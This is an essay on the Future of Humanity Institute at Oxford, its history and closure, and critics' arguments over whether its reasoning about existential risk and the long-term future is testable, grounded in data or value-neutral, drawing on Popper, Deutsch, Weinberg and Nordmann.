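# Philosophy or science? Critics of the Future of Humanity Institute's reasoning about the long-term future

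## What the institute did and what its critics object to

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its researchers wrote about human extinction, artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, the ethics of altering human beings, and how far a civilisation could spread through space. Two of their books reached a wide audience. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. *The Precipice* (2020), by Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, surveys threats to humanity.

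Most of this work draws on two ideas, existential risk and longtermism. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A disease that could kill everyone poses such a risk, as does a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people went on living under it. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist might fund research on preventing extinction before funding a clinic that helps only people alive now.

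### From philosophy faculty to closure

FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy because Bostrom worked there. He was a postdoctoral fellow when he learned that James Martin, a wealthy IT entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future. According to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part paid for a few people at FHI for three years. The early work suited the faculty well enough because it dealt mainly with the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs, genetics or devices to improve normal human abilities. FHI also shared offices with an Oxford centre for practical ethics.

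FHI's research then moved away from the faculty's own subjects. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who joined in 2006, describes this shift in FHI's final report, Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Around 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012, started a programme on AI governance in 2017, and set up a team on biological risks. At its peak, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, it had about 40 staff. Bostrom later said, in a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted, that most of the research team were by then non-philosophers. The faculty still controlled appointments, and Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose disciplines belonged to other faculties.

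In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI's closing statement refers to "administrative headwinds", and Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. In his report, Sandberg puts some of the blame on FHI, which he thinks invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would take its messages. The faculty and FHI also disagreed about what counts as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

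A rival account attributes the institute's closure partly to a 1996 email in which Bostrom asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He published an apology for it in January 2023. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's sharpest critics, understood the email to be the "last straw" for the philosophers, according to press coverage that Drezner quotes. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure, and Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted him. The hiring freeze came more than two years before the email became public.

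In its public statement, Oxford said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, that it decided after such consideration to close FHI, and that it recognises the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. In a second version, reported in the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither version cites the quality or method of the research, so the closure is poor evidence on whether FHI reasoned well. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similar large questions in a more conventional academic style, had survived in the same faculty.

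### A philosophy whose aim is prediction

Bostrom had described this kind of research eight years before FHI opened, while he was at the London School of Economics. His *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) proposed "a philosophy whose aim is prediction". He argued that rapid technological change raised factual questions that belonged to no single science, and that because specialists didn't address them, they were left to politicians and the popular press, or to nobody.

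In the essay, Bostrom gives the task to a "polymath", a generalised scientist who knows enough about many fields to combine their results. He concedes that nobody can now become expert in everything, that an amateur will not advance theoretical physics, and that specialists remain as necessary as ever. But he wants some able people to spend their careers on the overview, working out which laws and facts matter for the goals of a society or of the species.

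Bostrom gives three reasons why philosophers should study the long-term future. First, philosophers have long been free to pursue any question that interests them. Many philosophers believe the separate sciences grew out of that freedom, so a new subject might too. Second, their training in analysis and in clarifying concepts gives them a good base, provided they then learn the science. Third, some old philosophical problems bear on what will happen. His main example is the doomsday argument, an attempt to infer how long humanity will probably last from a person's place in the order of human births.

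His treatment of extraterrestrial life shows how the method is supposed to go. In 1996 NASA had reported possible traces of life in a meteorite from Mars, a finding that other scientists soon disputed. Bostrom asks what would follow if life really had arisen there independently. Two origins in one solar system would suggest that life is common, and he puts the number of habitable planets in the visible universe at about 100 billion billion. He then lists four assumptions:

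- primitive life has a significant chance of evolving into something with our level of technology;
- a civilisation at that level, if it prospers for a few hundred years more, will probably learn to build self-replicating space probes;
- such a civilisation could colonise space cheaply and has a significant chance of choosing to;
- we would notice if the colonisers came past.

If all four assumptions held, another civilisation would almost certainly have reached us already. None has, so at least one assumption is false. Bostrom gives this conclusion a probability above 0.99. The second assumption is the most worrying, because it could be false if civilisations tend to destroy themselves soon after reaching our stage. A fossil on Mars would therefore be evidence about whether humanity will survive the next hundred years.

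The argument is logically tight, but its inputs are imprecise. "Significant chance" has no number attached, and Bostrom admits that evolutionary biologists could not say with any confidence how often primitive life leads to anything like an ape. He calls the reasoning speculative and "flaky", partly because he is keeping it short and partly "because that's the way it is". The argument does show where evidence would change the answer, such as the long delays in evolution that might mark an improbable step.

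The essay also gives warnings similar to the objections of FHI's critics. Bostrom agrees that parts of the literature on alien life use naive statistics whose numbers give "a false sense of achieved rigor". He asks people who speculate to help outsiders distinguish between fantasy, speculation, reasonable extrapolation and well-confirmed science. He also wants values kept out of the predictions, so the polymath should tell people that X is the most efficient action if they want A, and Y if they want B, rather than telling them to do X. Much of the later dispute is about whether FHI followed these rules.

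### How FHI described its own methods

Sandberg's report gives the fullest account of how the institute saw its own way of working. One method it names is "quantitative methods for qualitative insight," which means using rough numbers to settle a question that is not about a number, such as which of two problems matters more. If one factor looks a million times larger than another, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the two errors together can shrink the gap by at most a factor of ten thousand. The first factor is still a hundred times larger, so the ranking holds even though both estimates are very rough.

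Ord's work on global health uses this kind of argument. He showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who fails to compare them could easily lose 99% of the good the money might have done. Those figures come from programmes that people have run and studied. FHI applied the same kind of argument to the far future, where the inputs are physical limits and guesses about what people will do. It is much harder there to say that an estimate is wrong by at most a factor of a hundred, and the method gives no answer without some such limit on the error.

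FHI took a second technique, exploratory engineering, from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology who joined in 2011. Its practitioners describe a machine that nobody can yet build and use established physics and standard engineering to calculate what it would do. A sound design sets a lower bound on what future technology could do. Sandberg and his colleague Stuart Armstrong applied the technique to travel between galaxies and concluded that earlier authors had underestimated how puzzling the absence of visible aliens is. Physics can show that such a machine is possible, but not whether or when anyone will build it.

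The report also acknowledges that FHI preferred subjects with no settled method, which Sandberg calls "pre-paradigmatic". Bostrom told Ough that he hired for brainpower and for a willingness to work "where there is not yet a very clear methodology". The staff would check whether a topic could be investigated at all, produce a nontrivial result, attract other researchers and then hand the topic on. Individuals approached problems differently. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes Bostrom sorting vague concepts into categories, Ord quantifying everything and Drexler starting from a blueprint.

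The lack of method did not last in at least one field, AI safety. Some AI practitioners doubted that the field contained any real science, and partly for that reason FHI's members submitted papers to the ordinary AI conferences. Other FHI research was conventional from the start, such as a 2021 paper in *Science* by Jan Brauner and colleagues that estimated how well government measures had worked against COVID-19. The objections apply to the work that made FHI famous, but not to all of its research.

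### Terms for reasoning about uncertainty

A few terms from probability and forecasting come up on both sides of the argument.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain.

A subjective probability is a number for how strongly someone believes a claim, not a measured frequency. In 1997, for example, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50%.

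A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. If 30 out of 1,000 similar volcanoes erupted in the last century, the base rate is 3% per century.

That set of past cases is called the reference class, and the choice of class can determine the answer. A volcanologist who counted only volcanoes with recent tremors would get a different rate for the same mountain. In a footnote to his essay, Bostrom points out that the doomsday argument gives one prediction if the class contains only human beings and another if it also includes intelligent machines descended from our civilisation.

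Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of 50 events, about ten of them happen.

### Three separate objections

Calling a piece of work philosophy is a criticism only when the work is presented as something else, such as a forecast or a neutral finding. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by Ord, William MacAskill and Krister Bykvist, is about how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, and nobody criticises it for lacking experiments. But FHI made larger claims for some of its work. Bostrom's essay describes its questions as empirical. In its closing statement, the institute claimed to have shown that rigorous research on humanity's future is possible. Its staff gave evidence to the British parliament, and in 2021 the prime minister quoted Ord's *The Precipice* at the United Nations. A politician who hears that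 a risk is one in ten cannot tell from the figure whether it comes from a long record of past cases or from one thoughtful person's judgement.

Critics make three complaints, often without separating them: the claims cannot be tested, the numbers have no basis, and value judgements are presented as findings. A statement can be open to one of these complaints but not the others. Bostrom's forecast of superintelligence is easy to test, since its 40 years end around 2037, and it contains no value judgement, but the basis for its 50% figure is open to question. The estimate of asteroid risk does have a basis, because astronomers can count craters and track orbits, but people can dispute whether preventing a very rare disaster should come before treating malaria.

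The complaint about testability comes mainly from philosophers of science. A claim is testable if some possible observation would count against it, and for many statements about the far future, no one now alive seems able to make such an observation. Bostrom anticipated this complaint about his Technology Postulate, which holds that, if civilisation survives, several things from a list that includes superhuman intelligence, unlimited lifespan and the start of galactic colonisation will be feasible within 70 years. He called it "obviously testable", the simplest test being to wait. That is correct, but waiting is little help to a government that has to set a research budget before 2067. Writers on culture and media make a broader version of the complaint. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Dejan Grba (2025) groups existential risk studies and longtermism with futurism and science fiction as varieties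 of AI speculation, and blames the field's bold predictions partly on its vague basic assumptions.

Risk analysts and forecasting researchers are more concerned with the numbers. Their favourite example is Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten existential risk from AI over the coming century. He starts from a prior, a probability based on his overall impressions before he looks at the detailed evidence. He understands experts to put the chance of general AI arriving within the century at about one in two, and he thinks it would be hard to make such systems share human values. *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020), a review of Ord's book from the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, calls this "a hunch, a survey of hunches, and some speculation". The description is rude but mostly fair, because the estimate isn't based on any measured frequency.

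These objections don't show that Ord should have withheld his estimates. Bostrom's argument in his essay still seems right that people will base large decisions on guesses about these matters whether or not they admit it, and that a government that spends nothing on a risk has in effect guessed that it is small. Critics can at least dispute a stated number, as the philosopher David Thorstad does in an interview, Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad*, where he argues that estimates of existential risk are too high. His criticism also shows that some of the objections to the numbers come from within philosophy. FHI's own researchers had doubts too. Sandberg concedes in his report that surveys of AI experts reveal little consensus and that there is good reason to distrust them as forecasts. In a 2010 paper, Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg warned that when scientists calculate a very small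 risk, the chance that they have made a mistake may be larger than the risk itself. If an analysis puts a disaster at one in a billion, and one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error, the reader has learned very little about how likely the disaster is.

Political theorists and humanities scholars make the complaint about values, and they usually begin with the definition of existential risk. CAPAS, a research centre at Heidelberg University, observes that Bostrom's 2002 definition protects "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might one day mean machines, and counts anything that drastically curtails that life's "potential" as a catastrophe. By this reading, a political movement that permanently halted technological progress would be an existential risk, however content people were afterwards. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to the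 boundaries of the field. A search of JSTOR, an archive of mostly humanities and social science research, gives 66,809 results for "human extinction" and just over a hundred for "existential risk", and the chapter faults Bostrom for keeping to his own selective terms.

Other critics look at where the definition came from. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, by SJ Beard and Émile Torres, divides the field's history into three waves and describes the first as openly transhumanist, or committed to using technology to take humans beyond their present biological limits. *Extinctiopolitics* (Davidson 2022) draws attention to the field's powerful supporters. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021), which itself carries an FHI affiliation, calls for separating the study of extinction from the ethics of extinction.

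Bostrom's 1997 rule, to state what serves each goal and leave the choice of goal open, answers part of this objection. It works for advice on means, because anyone who wants to prevent a pandemic can use a finding about laboratory leaks. It helps less with the definition of existential catastrophe, because "potential" means nothing until someone says which futures are worth having. Two people could agree on every fact about a small, stable humanity that never leaves the Earth, and one could call it a success while the other called it an existential catastrophe.

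## Can claims about the far future be tested at all?

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper published what he considered a proof that nobody can predict the course of human history. He had Marxism and fascism in mind. Vaden Masrani, who was a graduate student in machine learning when he began writing against longtermism in 2020, applies the proof to FHI in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, accusing its scholars of attempting such predictions. If he has applied Popper correctly, much of FHI's work fails regardless of its details. Scientists test a theory by working out what it implies under stated conditions and checking whether that happens. If no theory can have implications for the course of history, claims about that course can't be tested this way.

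### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" he meant an approach to social science whose main aim is to predict history, by finding the laws or trends that supposedly drive it. The core of the argument is short:

- The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
- No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
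- Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicists are attempting the impossible.

It is hard to deny that knowledge shapes history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives antibiotics as an example, and Thomas Malthus as a forecaster whose prediction failed because of new knowledge. Malthus reasoned that population would outrun the food supply and bring mass starvation, but he could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

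The argument depends mostly on the claim that knowledge is unpredictable. Popper found that claim convincing in itself, since anyone who could fully describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He also gave a formal proof in a later book, *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. He considered a machine that answers every well-defined question about the future correctly but needs time to work out each answer. To predict its own answer tomorrow, the machine has to do tomorrow's work first, so it cannot finish the prediction before the event. Popper extended the point to scientists and whole societies.

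This proof rules out knowing exactly what a discovery will be before it is made, but not having a rough idea of what people will find out, or when. In the comments under his first essay, Masrani himself distinguishes predicting that physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics with general relativity from predicting what the unified theory will be. The proof rules out only the second. Popper also limited his conclusion to the parts of history that new knowledge can affect. The number of 70-year-olds in 2060 depends mostly on people who are already alive, while the weapons of 2060 depend on research that nobody has done yet.

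McDonough also notes that Popper's argument is limited to predictions made by "rational or scientific method". He thinks it therefore defeats Marx, who claimed to have found scientific laws of history, but not Oswald Spengler, whose account of the decline of civilisations rests on intuition. FHI could escape the argument in the same way by presenting its forecasts as intuitions, but it would then have to give up the claim that they come from rigorous research.

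### Prediction and prophecy

Popper accepted conditional predictions, which state that a certain result will follow if certain conditions hold. Economists make such predictions about taxes, and other people can check them when the conditions occur. Popper objected to unconditional prophecy, the claim that something will happen whatever the conditions. He thought historicists make such prophecies because they mistake trends for laws. Laws of physics hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Masrani illustrates the mistake with parents who expect their child to be fifty feet tall at fifty because the child was one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two.

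A published forecast can also change what it describes. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak, and reform it enough to avoid a revolution. This was a problem for Marx's theory, which held that the revolution was bound to come, but FHI published its forecasts in order to change the outcome. Ord wrote *The Precipice* so that readers would help prevent the catastrophes in it. Masrani's comparison of longtermism with Marxism is therefore weak where extinction is concerned, since a disaster that people can prevent is not historically inevitable.

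The objection is stronger for technology. Bostrom's Technology Postulate applies only if civilisation survives, but that condition barely limits the claim. The rest is a dated forecast that people will make several large discoveries. Bostrom did not claim to know how they would make them, so the Turing-style proof doesn't refute him. But no law connects the state of science in 1997 with superhuman intelligence by 2067, so the forecast rests on a trend and his judgement about how long it will last.

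Other FHI claims fit Popper's rules better. Bostrom's argument about fossils on Mars is conditional throughout, and a space mission could find out whether the fossils exist. The institute's calculations about travel between galaxies concern what physics permits. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) argued that Popper's critique goes too far and that some long-range claims can be studied in a falsifiable way. A year earlier, in the University of Oxford's *Philosophy of Physics Seminar* (2020), he had discussed why astronomers look far ahead when scientists are usually reluctant to: the systems they study are fairly simple, little disturbs them, and the theories are strong. None of this is true of human societies. Physics can therefore limit what a civilisation could do in a million years, but a government would learn almost nothing from such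 limits about how likely extinction is this century.

### Deutsch on probabilities

FHI's best-known claims are probabilities rather than conditional predictions or flat prophecies, and Popper's argument about history does not mention probabilities. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, extends the argument to them in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Zender's *The Unknowable Future* quotes Deutsch's claim that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will affect the result. One of his cautionary examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that the most important laws of physics had already been discovered. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades.

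*David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* summarises a talk Deutsch gave in Oxford in 2011, in which he contrasted humanity's future with Russian roulette. A player knows that the revolver has six chambers and what each outcome would be. Nobody has such a list for civilisation, because some outcomes depend on ideas no one has had yet. Deutsch also thinks forecasts tend towards pessimism, because today's forecaster can see the threats but not the remedies people will invent. In *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from the ninth chapter of his book, he imagines a prisoner who can escape only by having a new idea. The prisoner can't know the idea today, so he shouldn't plan on the assumption that it will never come.

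Readers of the post raised two good objections. First, if the future is unknowable, Deutsch can't know that forecasts are too gloomy. Second, forecasters who suspect their forecasts are too gloomy can correct them by setting aside some probability for "a discovery that solves the problem", without knowing what the discovery is. This catch-all category fills the gap in a list of possible outcomes, but forecasters still don't know how much probability to give it, and they can't foresee new dangers either. In 1900 nobody could have listed nuclear war among the threats to civilisation, or treaties and early-warning systems among the remedies.

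### The dispute over Masrani's essays

Masrani's first essay, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, is a reply to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who had argued that the best action is usually the one with the best effects on the very distant future. Masrani (2020) used Popper's argument, writing that a person living in 1200 could not have assigned any probability to the invention of the internet, because that person could not have conceived of it. He also called strong longtermism unfalsifiable, because its defenders choose both the probabilities and the number of future lives, and no data limit the choice. In a companion essay, his friend Ben Chugg focused more on how mistakes are corrected. He argued that people improve their moral and practical ideas by trying them and seeing what goes wrong, and that someone who works only for effects a thousand years away never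 gets that correction.

In the essay's most technical argument, Masrani claims that probabilities over all possible futures are undefined because the set of possible futures is infinite. It includes one in which somebody shouts "1", another in which somebody shouts "2", and so on. He illustrates the problem with an infinite row of alternating black and white balls. The probability of drawing a black ball seems to be one half, but if the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones come before each white one, it seems to be two thirds.

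This argument held up poorly in the discussion. Max Daniel, a researcher at FHI, replied that by the same reasoning he could not estimate how many guests would come to his Christmas party, because infinitely many things could happen on the way there. Other commenters pointed out that mathematicians routinely define probabilities on infinite sets. Masrani then explained that he had instead meant that many probability distributions are possible, and that without data nobody has a good reason to choose one. This objection, that the numbers have no basis, is serious, but it does not depend on infinity and would apply equally to a forecast with two possible outcomes.

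The exchange about climate change was more useful. Daniel argued that predicting the climate of 2100 differs only in degree from predicting dangerous AI. New knowledge will affect the batteries, carbon capture and political decisions that the climate in 2100 depends on, yet nobody concludes that governments should do nothing. Masrani answered that climate forecasts use laws, such as those governing the greenhouse effect, while AI forecasts use trends.

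Each of them is partly right. Climate scientists take several possible paths for carbon emissions and use physics to calculate the warming on each, without predicting which one people will follow. Their results are therefore conditional predictions of the kind Popper accepted. AI forecasters can also write down several paths for computing power, but they lack a well-tested theory of what a system with that much computing power would do. That difference justifies much wider uncertainty about AI, but not silence or confident dismissal. In his reply to Daniel, Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what human minds can). But if nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, nobody can foresee that AGI won't arrive in that time.

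### Probabilities without frequencies

Masrani argues in *Probabilities Without Measurements* that probability calculations always need a dataset. Defenders of subjective probability reply that people reveal probabilities whenever they have to choose, whether or not they have data. One commenter on Deutsch's talk gives the example of a choice between receiving £9 if a claim is true and £1 if it is false. If your probability for the claim is *P*, the first option is worth 9*P* pounds to you on average and the second is worth 1 − *P*. These are equal when *P* is one tenth, so if you can't decide between them, your probability is 10%. By varying the sums, the questioner can find your probability for any claim.

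A related argument is that a person's probabilities should be consistent. If they break the rules of probability, and the person will take either side of a bet at those odds, an opponent can arrange bets that make a profit whatever happens. This is a good reason for consistency, but as a commenter in the debate over Masrani's essay noted, it doesn't oblige anyone to assign probabilities in the first place. It also can't settle a disagreement, because the odds a person will accept describe that person's beliefs. One person may put extinction this century at 10% and another at one in a million, and both can be consistent.

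Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, offered a simpler case for using probabilities. Suppose you must bet either that next year's population will be at least 8 billion or that it will be at least 7 billion. You should obviously choose 7 billion, which would make no sense if both probabilities were undefined. His critic answered that logic alone settles this bet, because any world with 8 billion people also has 7 billion. That is correct, so Thornley's example is of little help with harder cases. Another participant thought that people could use a range of probabilities instead of precise numbers and look for actions that do reasonably well across the whole range.

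The astronomer Martin Rees gave our civilisation no better than even odds of reaching the end of this century "without a serious setback". Without a definition of "serious setback", no one will be able to say in 2100 whether one happened. Even with a precise definition, the outcome alone could not refute the estimate, because a 50% chance is compatible with either result.

Researchers can check the calibration of a set of probabilities, but not of a single one. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of 100 unrelated events, usually between four and sixteen of them will happen. If 40 happen, the forecaster was wrong, even though no single event proved it. Extinction can't provide a set like this because it can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Researchers can only score the same people on other questions that will be settled sooner,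 and then judge how much of that skill carries over.

### Questions that science can ask but not answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg ran into the same difficulty with nuclear power. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His first example is the effect of weak radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators accepted for the public, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting that increase directly would require about 8 billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

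The experiment needs so many mice because mutation rates vary by chance between groups, and a tiny increase can't be distinguished from that variation unless the groups are huge. The number required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. With a dose 30 times stronger, about 10 million mice would be enough. Researchers can get indirect evidence by extrapolating from high doses, but this requires an assumption about what happens at low doses. Someone who uses the record of ordinary pandemics to estimate the chance of one that kills everyone has much the same problem.

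Weinberg's treatment of reactor accidents is even closer to FHI's subject. Engineers list the ways a reactor could fail, look up how often each component breaks, and combine the figures. The result might be one catastrophe per 10 million reactor-years. Checking it would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Weinberg distrusted such calculations, partly because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. FHI's warning about mistakes in risk calculations, nearly forty years later, came from the same concern.

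Weinberg's category also covers questions that would remain hard even with unlimited money. Some depend on how particular people will behave. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do, and no social science could have predicted it. Others are about what is valuable, which Weinberg thought no amount of facts could settle.

The study of existential risk includes questions of all these sorts, and they need different treatment. The frequency of large asteroid impacts is a question for ordinary science. The chance that an engineered virus could kill everyone resembles the reactor problem, since analysts can study some of the steps but can't observe the whole event or be sure their list is complete. The probability of nuclear war depends heavily on a few leaders, as it did in 1962. What counts as a loss of humanity's potential is a question of value,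 and Weinberg would have left it to the political process.

Advanced AI is harder to classify. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, complained that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. In 1997, when there was nothing to examine, the question of how a future AI system would behave was in the second group. Researchers can study parts of it as people build the systems.

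Weinberg wanted scientists to answer whatever science could answer about trans-scientific questions, and then to let experts who disagreed challenge one another in public hearings. He also insisted that no finite experiment can prove something completely harmless. People who dismiss a risk as speculative therefore can't point to a decisive test either.

### Scientific caution and the study of extinction

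Engineers often face untestable questions. Weinberg describes how, when they are unsure how a new alloy will behave, they make the part stronger than they expect it needs to be. Scientists are cautious in another way, in that they avoid asserting what they can't yet show. Waiting for evidence about a new particle does little harm, but by the time the evidence about a threat that could kill everyone is conclusive, there may be no one left to use it.

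Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, develops this problem in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019). He focuses on what institutions reward more than on individual scientists. Grants and promotions favour projects that will reliably yield publishable results, which usually means small steps with familiar methods. That is sensible in a mature field, but Currie thinks it suits existential risk badly, because the possibilities are poorly understood and the problems cross disciplines, so researchers need to explore more widely. He calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives match the state of knowledge about its subject, and argues that incentives should change where they don't match. His argument gives some support to FHI's preference for subjects without a settled method, and to its complaints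 about its faculty.

Freer exploration will also produce more bad ideas, so researchers need a way to reject them. Currie's earlier book on geology and palaeontology, *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), suggests one. Researchers in those fields can't rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs, so they combine fossils, chemical traces, models and comparisons with living animals, and gain confidence when sources with different weaknesses agree. Researchers studying human extinction could likewise combine evidence from historical disasters, laboratory work, models and expert judgement.

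Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence when the sources are not independent. The chemical traces a geologist measures don't change because a colleague has found a fossil. But an expert who has read *Superintelligence* may give a high probability of disaster because of it, and a modeller may then use that probability as an input. The book, the expert's estimate and the model's result would then agree, but they would all rest on the same argument.

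## Imagined scenarios and the burden of proof

An idea can also gain credibility because serious people keep discussing it. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made this complaint in March 2006 at an Oxford conference on life extension and human enhancement. The host was the James Martin Institute, named after the donor who paid for FHI's first staff. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) developed the talk into a case against "speculative ethics", ethical debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way. While Popper had argued that nobody can foresee new knowledge, Nordmann objected that people who debate the ethics of a future technology often don't ask whether it is coming.

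Nordmann was writing mainly about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts at the time expected it to deliver everything from limitless goods to immortality. He criticises both opponents and supporters of human enhancement because they argue as if the technology were about to arrive.

### How an "if" becomes a "then"

He objects to sentences that start with a possible technology and end with a demand for action now. If engineers learn to build goods molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, for example, we must prepare our economies for an age of abundance. Or if machines increasingly act on their own, we must change the criminal law to hold them responsible. The speaker admits in the first half that the technology may never exist, but forgets this in the second half.

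Nordmann's starkest example is about ageing. He accepts that if doctors could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. He thinks that in the debate this gets shortened to the claim that anyone who doubts that research will soon bring immortality is complicit in murder. He cites nobody who goes quite that far, though the nearest is Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between saving a life with medicine and saving it by defeating old age.

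Nordmann calls this shortening a sleight of hand, because it leads the audience to believe that a possible technology is coming, without any evidence about the technology. Some speakers extrapolate from accelerating progress in computing to everything else. Others assume that engineers will be able to build whatever the laws of physics allow. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan described farming, plumbing and clothes as earlier attempts to transcend human nature, which makes enhancement look like one more step. Nordmann replies that plumbing made the world easier for human bodies to live in but did not change the bodies themselves. He contrasts these arguments with the response to climate change, where people first checked that the warming trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

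Evidence can answer this objection. *Against nanoethics*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, lists some of the checks Nordmann wanted. Historians and statisticians would examine the claim that technology grows exponentially, and a scientific academy would report on whether Drexler's kind of nanotechnology could work.

Nordmann also regards ethical concern as a scarce resource and thinks people waste it on incredible futures. His example of a neglected subject is deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that can relieve tremors or severe depression. The treatment already existed and could alter a patient's mood, yet he thought imagined mind-reading machines drew attention away from it.

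He doesn't measure how much attention anyone diverted, and the cases in King, Whitaker and Jones's *Speculative Ethics* are mixed. Nanotechnology fits his complaint well. In 1986 Drexler described self-replicating machines that might turn the world into "grey goo". He later concluded that nanoscale manufacturing doesn't need such machines, but the fear persisted, and it probably took up time that ethicists could have spent on the toxicity of real nanomaterials. Genetics fits less well. Francis Collins, who directed the US genome institute, imagined in 1999 that by 2010 a doctor would give a healthy young patient a battery of genetic tests and prescribe preventive drugs based on the results. That didn't happen on time. But the Human Genome Project had set aside 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, including the use of genetic information by employers and insurers. This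 work led to useful guidelines and laws, which suggests that ethicists can do good work on a mistaken timetable if they have picked the right problem.

Nordmann's last objection is that some questions about enhanced people make no sense. He argues that nobody has a standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he wonders whether a crowd of them would start fighting. He thinks people avoid this difficulty by treating a person as a machine with separate settings and asking for more memory or a longer life. The objection is weak against warnings about extinction, since anyone can understand what it would mean for everybody to die. It is a bigger problem for the other part of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the loss of humanity's potential, because judging that potential means comparing lives very different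 from any that people know.

### Two arguments from FHI

Two of Nordmann's examples come from FHI authors. In 2006 Bostrom and Ord published a test for status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. If someone thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent, Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to make people less intelligent. Someone who thinks that would be bad too apparently believes that the present level is about the best possible, and ought to be able to explain why. Someone who can't may be biased.

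Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord add a second test in "The Reversal Test". In their scenario, a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors can permanently raise it by the same amount to compensate. Years later the chemical disappears, leaving everyone cleverer than before. Someone who wouldn't want the doctors to undo the increase has to explain why the same gain would have been bad without the chemical.

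Nordmann objects that Bostrom and Ord reverse the burden of proof. Anyone who wants action on global warming has to produce evidence that the threat is real, but Bostrom and Ord ask people who won't prepare for an unknowable future to prove that they aren't biased. He compares them to creationists who demand that biologists either prove evolution with certainty or accept creationism as an equal.

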